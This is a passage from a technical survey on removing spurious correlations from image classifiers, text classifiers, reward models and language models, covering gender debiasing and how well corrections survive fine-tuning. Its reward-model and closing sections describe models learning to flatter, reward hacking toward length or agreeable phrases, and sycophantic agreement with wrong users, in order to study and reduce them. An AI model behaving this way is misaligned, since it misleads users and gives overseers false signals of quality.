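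Alavi's own method, which corrects the model through its data, depends on the quality of its edits. It beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset with two artefacts, when it had a library of exact edits for each benchmark. With edits from a generator, it did worse than with exact edits but still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks.

### Frozen layers and later training

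Delzer and Bender warn that anyone who fine-tunes a network after inserting the projection must keep the layers before it frozen. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected activations, the formula for h implies that the earlier layers receive (I − vvᵀ)g, which removes the component of g along v and leaves the rest unchanged. As long as the artefact still predicts the label in the training data, fine-tuning those layers can lower the loss by encoding the artefact along another direction, which the projection does not remove. RR-ClArC has the same weakness because its penalty also uses a fixed v, and Dreyer and colleagues freeze the earlier layers for that reason.

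In the linear example, a frozen projection survived further training because nothing trainable came before it. A developer who later fine-tunes a whole image classifier does not have that protection. Dreyer and colleagues say that fine-tuning all layers on clean data is possible in principle, but they do not report testing it. Clean data would also be an easier test than data containing the artefact, because the artefact would no longer help to predict the label.

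DFR and CFKD, as Delzer and Bender used them, change only the last layer. The artefact is therefore still present in the activations, and retraining the last layer on the original images could restore the old reliance on it. Delzer and Bender do not report training a corrected classifier further on biased images, and neither do Dreyer and colleagues or Bareeva and colleagues, so it is unknown how long any of the five corrections would last.

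## Text classifiers and reward models trained on rewritten examples

Text has an advantage over images here because people can edit it by hand. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDb film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and vice versa. Each rewrite had to be coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers also rewrote examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, they changed one sentence and kept the other, producing one rewrite for each of the two labels the pair didn't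 already have.

Most of the augmentation in earlier sections changed a spurious feature and kept the label. These workers changed the features that determine the label and flipped it, so they didn't have to identify the spurious ones. A word they left unchanged appears once under each label, so it no longer predicts either. Linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The rewrites kept these words but flipped the labels, which reversed the associations. Training on both sets removed these associations.

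Flipping the label gives a counterpart to the augmentation identity. If the original has label y, its rewrite has label −y, and the model's predictions are a and b, then

½[(a − y)² + (b + y)²] = ((a + b)/2)² + ((a − b)/2 − y)².

In a linear model, words that appear in both texts add the same amount to a and b, so they affect only the first term on the right, which acts as a penalty. The changed words have to fit the label through the second term.

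### Accuracy inside and outside the training domain

The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 rewrites. The SVM is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, the Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network, and BERT is a pretrained language model. All figures are percent accuracy.

| Classifier and training data | Original IMDb | Rewritten IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
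|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM, half rewrites | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| Bi-LSTM, originals only | 80.4 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, half rewrites | 81.5 | 92.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, half rewrites | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The large gains on rewritten reviews overstate the generalization, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test rewrites. BERT could tell a rewrite from an original 77.3% of the time, so the rewrites have a recognizable style. The last three columns are better evidence. Rewrites helped in all nine comparisons there, at a cost of less than two points on original IMDb reviews. (A network called ELMo-LSTM, not in the table, did slightly worse on Amazon reviews when its training data included rewrites.)

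How much the rewrites help can depend on their share of the training data. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,700 rewrites to 19,000 originals, BERT still classified 93.9% of rewritten reviews correctly. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often words occur with each label, classified only 48.4% correctly, down from 91.2% when half its training data were rewrites. Kaushik and colleagues did not train a corrected classifier further on original reviews alone, but this result suggests that a naive Bayes classifier would quickly lose the correction.

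The results for inference were less favorable. Including rewrites among BERT's 8,300 training pairs raised its accuracy on rewritten pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Joshi and He summarize three later studies, all from 2020, that looked for gains on other datasets. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman found that rewrites did not improve generalization for inference. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal found that rewrites help question answering only if they are much cheaper to produce than new examples, and Bowman and other colleagues reported that a rewrite costs about as much as a new example.

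### Features that the rewrites leave out

Joshi and He explain these disappointing results with the linear model from the first section. The label y is +1 or −1. The robust features x_r are normally distributed around yμ_r and the spurious features x_s around yμ_s, all with variance 1, and both mean vectors have length 1. The best weights that ignore x_s are μ_r/2 on the robust features. Without rewrites, least squares gives μ_r/3 on the robust features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones.

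Suppose the rewrites change only some of the robust features, with mean vector μ₁, to the values they would have under the opposite label. The remaining robust features appear equally often with both labels, as the spurious ones do, so the model gives both kinds of feature zero weight. Let q = ‖μ₁‖² be the share of the robust signal that the rewrites cover. The weights on the edited features are μ₁/(1 + q).

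Each model's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best robust model, on data where x_s carries no information. Without rewrites, this error is 1/6. With incomplete rewrites, it is (1 − q)/(2(1 + q)), which exceeds 1/6 when q is below one half. If the rewrites cover 30% of the signal (q = 0.3), the error is 0.27 instead of 0.17. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77 because their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited robust features. Correcting this narrows the range of q in which incomplete rewrites increase the error, but doesn't change the argument.

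To test the idea on real text, they sorted the rewritten inference pairs by type of edit, such as inserting a phrase or changing a number. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on 700 originals and 700 rewrites of a single type. On test pairs made by insertion, a model trained on insertions scored 79.3%, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. On pairs made by adding or removing a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary pairs scored 69.3%. So the rewrites had taught the model to rely less on evidence it would otherwise have used.

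This doesn't happen with every type of edit. On yes/no questions about a passage, training on single-word replacements also improved accuracy on several other types of edit. The harm mostly disappeared when rewrites made up only 10% of 7,000 inference examples, and the insertion model then did as well on negation as a model trained the ordinary way.

With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset that covers many genres, rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But collecting more rewrites of the existing kinds helped less than collecting more ordinary examples, and at around 2,000 examples the ordinary ones gave higher accuracy. The advantage of rewrites also depended on the pretrained model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with rewrites and 59.7% with ordinary examples, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with rewrites and 73.8% with ordinary examples. A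 stronger model may already use most of the features that the workers edited.

Rewriting can even strengthen a spurious correlation. Workers often turned a pair into a contradiction by adding "not", which made negation a better predictor of that label. On test pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on rewrites and 63.3% after training on ordinary examples.

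Looser edits are one possible remedy. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate rewrites that change more of the review. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification inside and outside the training domain, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human rewrites.

Another problem arises when a writer tries to change only the spurious feature. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) considers a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. In the example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. Sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone about products they disliked and in a neutral tone about products they liked. A positive review could therefore come from a straightforward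 reviewer who liked the product or a sarcastic one who disliked it. Reversing the reviewer's opinion would make the tone negative in the first case and neutral in the second.

An annotator who assumes the more likely case writes only the negative version. Unless the training data also includes neutral reviews with the same content, training doesn't require the classifier to treat the neutral version like the other two. Mouli and colleagues prove that augmentation based on only the most likely context never imposes a stronger invariance than intended and can impose a strictly weaker one. They recommend giving annotators all the likely contexts, or a random sample of them.

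### An invariance penalty without rewritten text

The first section mentioned penalties that need the value of the spurious feature Z for each training example but no rewritten text. Veitch and colleagues derive them from an exact definition of the goal. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if, for any given text, f(X(z)) is the same for every value z.

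Ordinary datasets contain only one of these texts, so a developer can't check the definition directly. But an invariant predictor f can use only X⊥, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. Any independence between X⊥ and Z in the data must therefore hold between f(X) and Z. The form of that independence depends on whether the label Y causes the text or the text causes the label.

Suppose a critic settles on a star rating Y and then writes a review to explain it, and let Z be the film's genre. Genre and rating may be associated, for instance because fans of romantic comedies rate everything generously. X⊥ then carries information about genre, but only because it reflects the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, X⊥ carries no information about genre, so f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.

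Now suppose that readers see a review and vote on its helpfulness Y, and let Z be the review's sentiment. Sentiment and votes may share a cause, such as the type of product. Z and X⊥ are connected only through Y, which both help to explain, and two causes of the same effect can be independent. The condition is therefore that f(X) is independent of Z across all reviews. Imposing this separately for helpful and unhelpful reviews would be wrong, because a review whose helpful votes owed little to its product type probably had better content. But if the association between Y and Z is purely spurious and comes only from how the sample was selected, the condition is again that f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

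Both conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance, but neither is sufficient. A model could raise its score for some reviews and lower it for others when their sentiment changes, and still have the same distribution of scores for each sentiment.

The penalty measures how far the data are from satisfying the condition. Let a and a′ be the model's outputs on two random examples with Z = 0, let b and b′ be its outputs on two with Z = 1, and let k be a similarity function that decreases with the distance between its arguments. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

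E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

With a suitable k, such as a Gaussian, this is zero only if the two output distributions are identical. The marginal penalty computes it over all examples, while the conditional penalty computes it separately for each label and adds the results.

### A penalty for the wrong causal structure

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty at various strengths. In one experiment, they added a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" in product reviews, so that the suffix was correlated with the star rating. The label causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the right one. With that penalty, as few as 1.4% of predictions changed when the suffix was swapped. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 2.8%, but only at strengths that impaired accuracy.

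They then used real reviews, with sentiment as the spurious feature, and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps when it predicted helpfulness votes, a task where the text causes the label. Another task was to predict whether a product is tagged as clothing, where the label causes the text. There, the conditional penalty reduced sensitivity, while the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without any penalty.

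In the clothing data, 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative reviews have the label 1. A perfect classifier that ignores sentiment would therefore predict 1 for 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones, and the marginal penalty penalizes this difference. The model can reduce the penalty by raising its scores for positive reviews and lowering them for negative ones, but to do so it has to use sentiment. The linear model in the first section learned a negative weight on the spurious feature for the same reason.

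The right penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and the label changed. In the helpfulness task, the ordinary classifier was worse than chance on test data where the association was strongly reversed, while classifiers with a low marginal MMD stayed accurate. They were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary classifier on data like the training set, where the spurious feature still helped predict the label.

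Researchers have tried both a conditional penalty and rewritten examples to reduce models' reliance on negation in natural language inference. The penalty substantially raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI with only a small loss in overall accuracy, whereas the crowd workers' rewrites made the negation problem worse. But Veitch and colleagues, who tested the penalty, recorded which training examples contained negation, while the crowd workers weren't told to balance it. The experiments also used different pretrained models and training data, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the choice of method alone.

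### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled with the one people preferred. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score r₁ and the other a score r₂, the standard Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). People often prefer longer or more agreeable answers, so the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length and flattery, and the language model then learns to write longer, more flattering answers.

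*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that corrects a reward model through its training data. A large language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Each answer and its rewrite form a pair with an ordinary preference label. To cover spurious features such as length or style without anyone having to list them, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any difference in score has to come from such features.

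The tie label works as an invariance regularizer. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is ½[log(1 + e^Δ) + log(1 + e^−Δ)], which is approximately log 2 + Δ²/8 when Δ is small. Here too, changing the data adds a penalty. Every version trained with ties was more robust than the version that used only the quality rewrites.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents *causal reward modeling*, which adds the MMD penalty to the reward model's loss instead. To correct for length, the method sorts answers into bins by length and penalizes differences between the bins' reward distributions. It therefore doesn't need counterfactual answers, which are difficult to write for length.

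In one test, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, Llama-3 8B used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. The conditional penalty worked better even though their causal diagram implies the marginal one, probably because they added the phrase according to which answer was preferred. Correct content is therefore correlated with the phrase across all answers, but not among the preferred answers or among the rejected ones, and the conditional penalty suits this situation.

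On film reviews, the conditional penalty gave the lowest bias but also the lowest accuracy. Wang and colleagues made sentiment data in which all the positive reviews mentioned one concept, such as music. Averaged over three concepts, the bias toward or against a positive answer was 18.2 points with the ordinary reward model, 11.7 with the marginal penalty and 6.2 with the conditional penalty. Accuracy on reviews that mention the concept was 73.9%, 88.0% and 57.6% respectively. Random guessing is 50% accurate on balanced data and has no bias, so part of the conditional penalty's low bias may reflect worse classification.

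A penalty can also cover several features at once. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and measured features such as length, variety of vocabulary and GPT-4o's rating of how much an answer flatters the user. The features also include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which a reward should presumably follow. The paper's method, PRISM, scored 87.8% with Llama-3 8B on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model with the same base model and mixture of training datasets scored 84.7%.

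On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. PRISM still chose correctly in only 46.9% of the hardest comparisons, so removing such correlations evidently doesn't guarantee that the reward tracks quality. Another reward model built on Llama-3.1 8B, with different training data, chose correctly in 53.0% of them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to train a reward model without a list of spurious features. Their method splits the model's activations into two parts and computes the reward from the first. An extra network learns to predict people's preferences from the second part, and training removes the information that makes this prediction possible. They report that the resulting rewards are less sensitive to length and flattery. It is not obvious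 why, because length predicts preferences in the training data. Training should therefore remove information about length from the second part, and nothing in the loss singles it out for removal from the first. The method also limits how much information the first part can hold, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Where the reward-model results can be compared

Very few of these results share a benchmark and a base model. The closest match is an experiment on RewardBench using Gemma-2-9B-it and the Bradley–Terry loss. Crome raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%, while RRM, an earlier data method that adds comparisons unrelated to the prompt, reached 83.5%.

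The method in this comparison that changes the training objective is CARP, from *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from an answer, assuming that this is easier when the answer is relevant. The reward model's loss becomes −log σ(r₁ − r₂ + k(s₁ − s₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, s₁ and s₂ are their reconstruction errors, and k is the chosen strength of the error term. This trains the reward model to give higher scores to answers with lower reconstruction errors. CARP raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

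CARP has the higher final score, but Crome has the larger gain over its uncorrected model. The uncorrected models differ by four points, probably because they were trained on different preference data. Crome used the UltraFeedback dataset, and CARP used 70,000 pairs from a larger collection.

Both methods also used the output of other language models. Crome's rewrites came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and CARP's decoder learned from answers by three large models. In a variant of the reward model that reads both answers together, Crome scored 87.8% with Gemini's rewrites and 85.2% with rewrites from the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, while the uncorrected model scored about 81%. Changing Crome's rewriter thus made a difference of 2.6 points, which is larger than the 1.3-point gap between CARP and Crome.

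Crome and CARP also have different side effects. Crome's largest gain was on safety questions, from 69.3% to 84.1%, but RRM beat it by three points on difficult chat questions. CARP has a problem with safety because a proper refusal can look irrelevant to a harmful request. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the preferred answer's reconstruction error exceeds the rejected answer's by too much.

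The more answers a reward model has to choose from, the more likely it is to overrate one of them. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-it write several answers per prompt, let each reward model pick one, and asked GPT-4 to judge the picks. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's pick beat the ordinary reward model's in 28.1% of cases and lost in 13.9%. With 32 answers, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Crome won about twice as often as it lost in both tests, although choosing among 32 answers puts much less pressure on a reward model than training a language model against it.

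## Gender associations in language models

A language model trained on internet text tends to predict "he" after "surgeon" and "she" after "nurse". Researchers have tried to weaken these associations by changing the training data, the training objective or the weights. They have also corrected a model, fine-tuned it for a task and then measured the associations again, a test that was missing for image and text classifiers.

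Researchers measure the link between gender and occupation in two ways. The first is a stereotype score, the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives the stereotypical version the higher probability, so 50 means no preference. The best-known test, StereoSet, covers gender stereotypes in general, not only those about occupations. The second measure uses a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a short online biography. For each of 28 occupations, researchers compare how often the classifier is right about women and about men, then average the differences to get the gender gap.

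### Swapped sentences

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives an example of gender-swapped augmentation. From "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe", the developer makes a copy with "she" in place of "he". Suppose a corpus has 80 such sentences with "he" and 20 with "she". Adding a swapped copy of each gives 100 of both, so the best prediction after "doctor" becomes 50% for each pronoun. Replacing every original with its copy would only reverse the ratio, so *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) kept both versions when it applied swapping to Maltese language models.

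Swapping words from a list can also produce false or ungrammatical sentences. "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March", which is almost always false. If the list pairs "her" with "his", "The manager called her" becomes "The manager called his". In French, changing "il est content" to "elle est content" leaves the adjective in the wrong form. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) adds grammar and context checks to the swapping procedure to catch such errors.

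### Changes to the training objective

One way to regularize a model against gender associations is adversarial training. A separate classifier tries to predict gender from the model's activations, while the model learns to do its task and make that prediction fail. Another way is to increase dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. This is meant to keep the model from learning unwanted associations between words. Dropout is much less targeted than adversarial training because it doesn't use any information about gender.

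### Removing gender with repeated projections

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the probe-based projection from the first section. They trained a linear probe to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this with a new probe each time until no linear probe did better than guessing.

They first tried this on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Words with similar original gender associations also still tended to lie close together. For example, "chemist" could still be near other scientific professions that were originally male-associated. Across professions, the correlation between a word's original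 gender association and the share of originally male-associated words among its neighbors fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

### What LEACE guarantees

A later method, *LEACE* (2023), needs only one projection. It rests on a theorem: if the average activation is the same for both genders, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. The converse also holds. Let x be the activations for one input, δ the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For two groups, and assuming that Σ is invertible, the LEACE formula simplifies to

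r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how far x lies toward one gender, using the weights Σ⁻¹δ of a linear probe. The subtraction moves x along δ, the pattern vector from the section on image classifiers. This is the linear correction that equalizes the averages with the smallest mean squared change to the activations.

Activations can still carry a lot of information about gender when their averages for men and women are equal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, p and g, where p is +1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and g is +1 for men and −1 for women. The two occupations are equally common, 90% of the surgeons are men, and 90% of the nurses are women. LEACE turns (p, g) into (p − 0.8g, 0). The first coordinate then averages zero for both men and women, so a linear probe trained on everyone learns nothing about gender. But among surgeons it is 0.2 for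 every man and 1.8 for every woman, so anyone who knows the occupation can tell the person's gender from it with certainty.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes a guarantee over the whole dataset from one that holds within each class of the task. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and for biographies they trained each probe on people from a single occupation. In the example, this method would remove g but leave p, which still indicates that a surgeon is probably a man. Satisfying both guarantees would require removing p too, which would also remove the occupation.

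The gender gap is a difference within occupations, so it can persist after LEACE. With activations from BERT, LEACE lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier, which is the last layer, on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

In a similar experiment that retrained the last layer after the projection, INLP lowered the gap from 0.184 to 0.095. But it used 300 probes, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The more lasting result may come from removing more information or from training the probes within occupations.

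### The 2021 comparison

Meade and colleagues compared five corrections on BERT and on GPT-2, an early text generator. For augmentation and dropout, they trained the models further on Wikipedia. INLP and SentenceDebias project gender directions out of the activations. SentenceDebias finds these directions from pairs of sentences with the gendered words swapped, so it uses the same kind of information as augmentation. The fifth method, Self-Debias, leaves the model unchanged and lowers the probability of words that the model would favor if prompted to discriminate.

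The table shows StereoSet gender scores, perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better) and average scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the corrected models for the GLUE tasks. Each cell gives the result for BERT, then for GPT-2.

| Correction | Stereotype score | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 / 62.7 | 4.5 / 30.2 | 77.7 / 73.0 |
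| Augmentation | 59.6 / 64.0 | 4.1 / 35.3 | 77.5 / 74.2 |
| Dropout | 60.7 / 63.4 | 4.2 / 37.4 | 76.3 / 73.2 |
| INLP | 57.3 / 60.2 | 6.2 / 42.5 | 76.8 / 73.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 / 56.1 | 4.5 / 65.5 | 77.8 / 72.6 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 / 60.8 | 5.5 / 31.9 | not applicable |

SentenceDebias produced the largest improvement, on GPT-2, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 50, so some of that improvement may come from the model getting worse at predicting text. Augmentation hardly changed BERT's score and made GPT-2's slightly worse. BERT's lower perplexity with augmentation probably comes from the extra training on Wikipedia, which the projection methods did not include.

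The GLUE scores changed by at most 1.5 points. Meade and colleagues suggest that if a correction removes something a model needs for a task, fine-tuning helps the model relearn it. Fine-tuning could also bring back the gender association.

### Weight edits in larger models

In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small editor networks that compute changes to a few of a language model's layers. Each edit starts from sentence pairs such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". One loss term penalizes the difference between the model's probabilities for the two sentences. Another keeps its probability for a meaningless version, which uses "fish" instead, close to what it was before the edit.

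The table gives StereoSet gender scores. The figures in parentheses show the change in the percentage of cases where the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one.

| Correction | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| Augmentation | 63.3 (−0.2) | not run | not run | not run |
| SentenceDebias | 68.0 (+0.3) | 68.9 (−2.7) | 68.4 (−0.6) | 68.6 (−0.2) |
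| INLP | 63.2 (−5.2) | 52.2 (−12.5) | 69.2 (+0.4) | 68.2 (−1.4) |
| BiasEdit | 49.4 (−8.8) | 48.6 (−4.8) | 46.2 (−8.8) | 49.2 (−13.4) |

BiasEdit's scores are the closest to 50 on all four models, but its editors were trained on StereoSet sentences and, at test time, computed their edits from batches of the test pairs themselves. The other methods had access to neither the sentences nor the test pairs. The comparison did not include an ordinary fine-tuning run with the same loss and pairs, so it does not show how much the editing contributed.

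It is also unclear whether the edits generalize. Xu and colleagues tested them on sentences with synonyms in place of the original words, but the uncorrected models' gender scores on these sentences were already between 45 and 53, which left little to correct. After the edits, Llama 3 moved closer to 50, GPT-2 and Gemma hardly changed, and Mistral moved further away, from 48.2 to 58.2.

The side effects were larger than the paper's phrase "little to no impact" suggests. Besides the 13.4-point loss in the table, Llama 3's average accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2% after edits for gender, race and religion. Reducing one bias can also make others worse, as *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found when it compared interventions on activations, weights and prompts.

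### Corrections made before fine-tuning

If a correction survived fine-tuning, one developer could correct a model once for everyone who later adapts it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether corrections do survive. They first trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from half of the biographies, with an adversarial penalty for encoding gender. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the network on the other half without the penalty. In a second experiment, the later task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and they measured the gap in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that go against them.

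| First stage | Correction in final stage | Occupation gap | Pronoun gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.83 | 8.04 |
| Biographies, no penalty | No | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Biographies, with penalty | No | 11.99 | 9.27 |
| None | Yes | 9.61 | not reported |

On biographies, a first stage with the penalty lowered the gap by 1.84 points, but a first stage without it already lowered the gap by 1.24. The penalty therefore accounts for only 0.60 points, which is close to the standard deviation between training runs (0.5). Applying the penalty during the final training accounts for 4.22 points. On pronouns, training on biographies first gave worse results than skipping that stage, and the penalty removed only about half of the harm.

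The correction lasted better in hate-speech detection, where the aim was to stop classifiers from raising false alarms over words such as "Muslim". Jin and colleagues used a different penalty there, based on how much the prediction changes when such a word is deleted, which they had found ineffective for gender. On test sentences built from templates, the measure of unequal false alarms was 21.5 without a first stage of training, 17.7 after an uncorrected first stage and 10.0 after a corrected one. Applying the penalty in the final training reduced it to 4.8.

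They also found a possible reason for this durability. The first stage had reduced both the influence of the identity words and the gradient of that influence with respect to the weights, so early fine-tuning steps would change the influence little. Freezing the corrected layers did not reliably help. It lowered the template measure from 12.2 to 7.8 in one transfer between hate-speech datasets but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 in the opposite direction.

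### Whether the fine-tuning data restores the link

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They altered RoBERTa in several ways, fine-tuned each version to classify occupations from biographies without pronouns, and compared the gender gaps in how well it recognized each occupation. In some versions, they subtracted the SentenceDebias directions from the model's word embeddings at various strengths. This reduced the model's association between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon if the surgeon was male. Across occupations, the gaps with the strongest correction had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps without correction.

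The two papers' findings on gender differ less than their conclusions suggest, because the effect Jin and colleagues found on biographies was small. Their clearest successes involved identity words and a penalty that did not work for gender. They also corrected their models by training on labeled examples of a related task, while Steed and colleagues applied a general projection before any such training. The experiments therefore can't show whether corrections made through the training objective last longer than those made through the weights.

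There is good evidence that the biographies alone can produce the gap. Steed and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network, which had no gender associations, on the biographies. It was less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but the two models' gaps had a correlation of 0.93. In a regression over all the versions, a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of the classifier's success rate on women to its success rate on men. Reducing the pretrained association by about as much as the correction did for nurses went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio, in the wrong direction.

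Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the pretrained model's gaps, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the original gaps. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling doesn't change the sentences themselves. Biographies of male and female surgeons can still mention different details, and a classifier can use those differences.

Pretraining can also affect whether a correction works. In a separate task of detecting toxic comments, deleting every mention of the identity terms from the fine-tuning data removed the original pattern of bias only in networks without pretraining. The pretrained model still tended to treat "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use the word in its pretraining text.

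So the biographies could have restored the association in the corrected models, but these experiments don't prove that they did. Proving it would require fine-tuning the same corrected model on biographies with the association and on biographies without it, and balancing the pronouns is not enough to remove the association from the biographies.

### Edits before and after fine-tuning

The order of the steps also matters for changes made directly to the weights. *GRADIEND* (2025) applied a learned weight change before or after fine-tuning several models on a small pronoun-reference task. GPT-2 lost the correction when it was fine-tuned afterward. The test is weak evidence about most of the other models, because fine-tuning alone reduced their measured bias and the weight change reduced it only slightly further. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found a similar loss in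 an image generator, where all four fine-tuning methods tested weakened edits to the link between gender and occupation.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be "essentially unbiased" too. The researchers learned weight changes on the base versions of Llama and Mistral, then added them to the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, where they still strongly reduced bias. But because they added the correction after fine-tuning, the experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning would undo it.

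Correcting the model during fine-tuning avoids the problem of order. *RobustDebias* (2026) changes the fine-tuning loss to give more weight to the worst cases. In one setting, BERT's gender bias score was 56.1 with this loss, compared with 63.8 with the ordinary loss, and the scores stayed fairly stable when fine-tuning took place in phases. They may not stay stable if a developer later fine-tunes the model with the ordinary loss.

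## Chat models that follow the user's stated opinion

A sycophantic language model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Compare these two prompts:

- *Clean:* Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra
- *With an opinion:* I'm fairly sure it's A, but I'd like your view. Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra

A model that picks B for the first prompt and A for the second can find the right answer but gives it up when the user disagrees. The user's opinion is a spurious feature that is unusually easy to work with, because a developer can add or delete it without changing the question. The developer can then use the model's response to the prompt without the opinion as the training target for the prompt with it, so nobody has to label any data. Researchers call this consistency training.

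### Training on the model's own clean answers

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method known as BCT. The developer asks the model a clean question and saves its response y, including any written reasoning. The developer then adds an opinion in favor of a randomly chosen option and fine-tunes the model to give the same response anyway. The loss is

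L_BCT = −log p(y | prompt with opinion),

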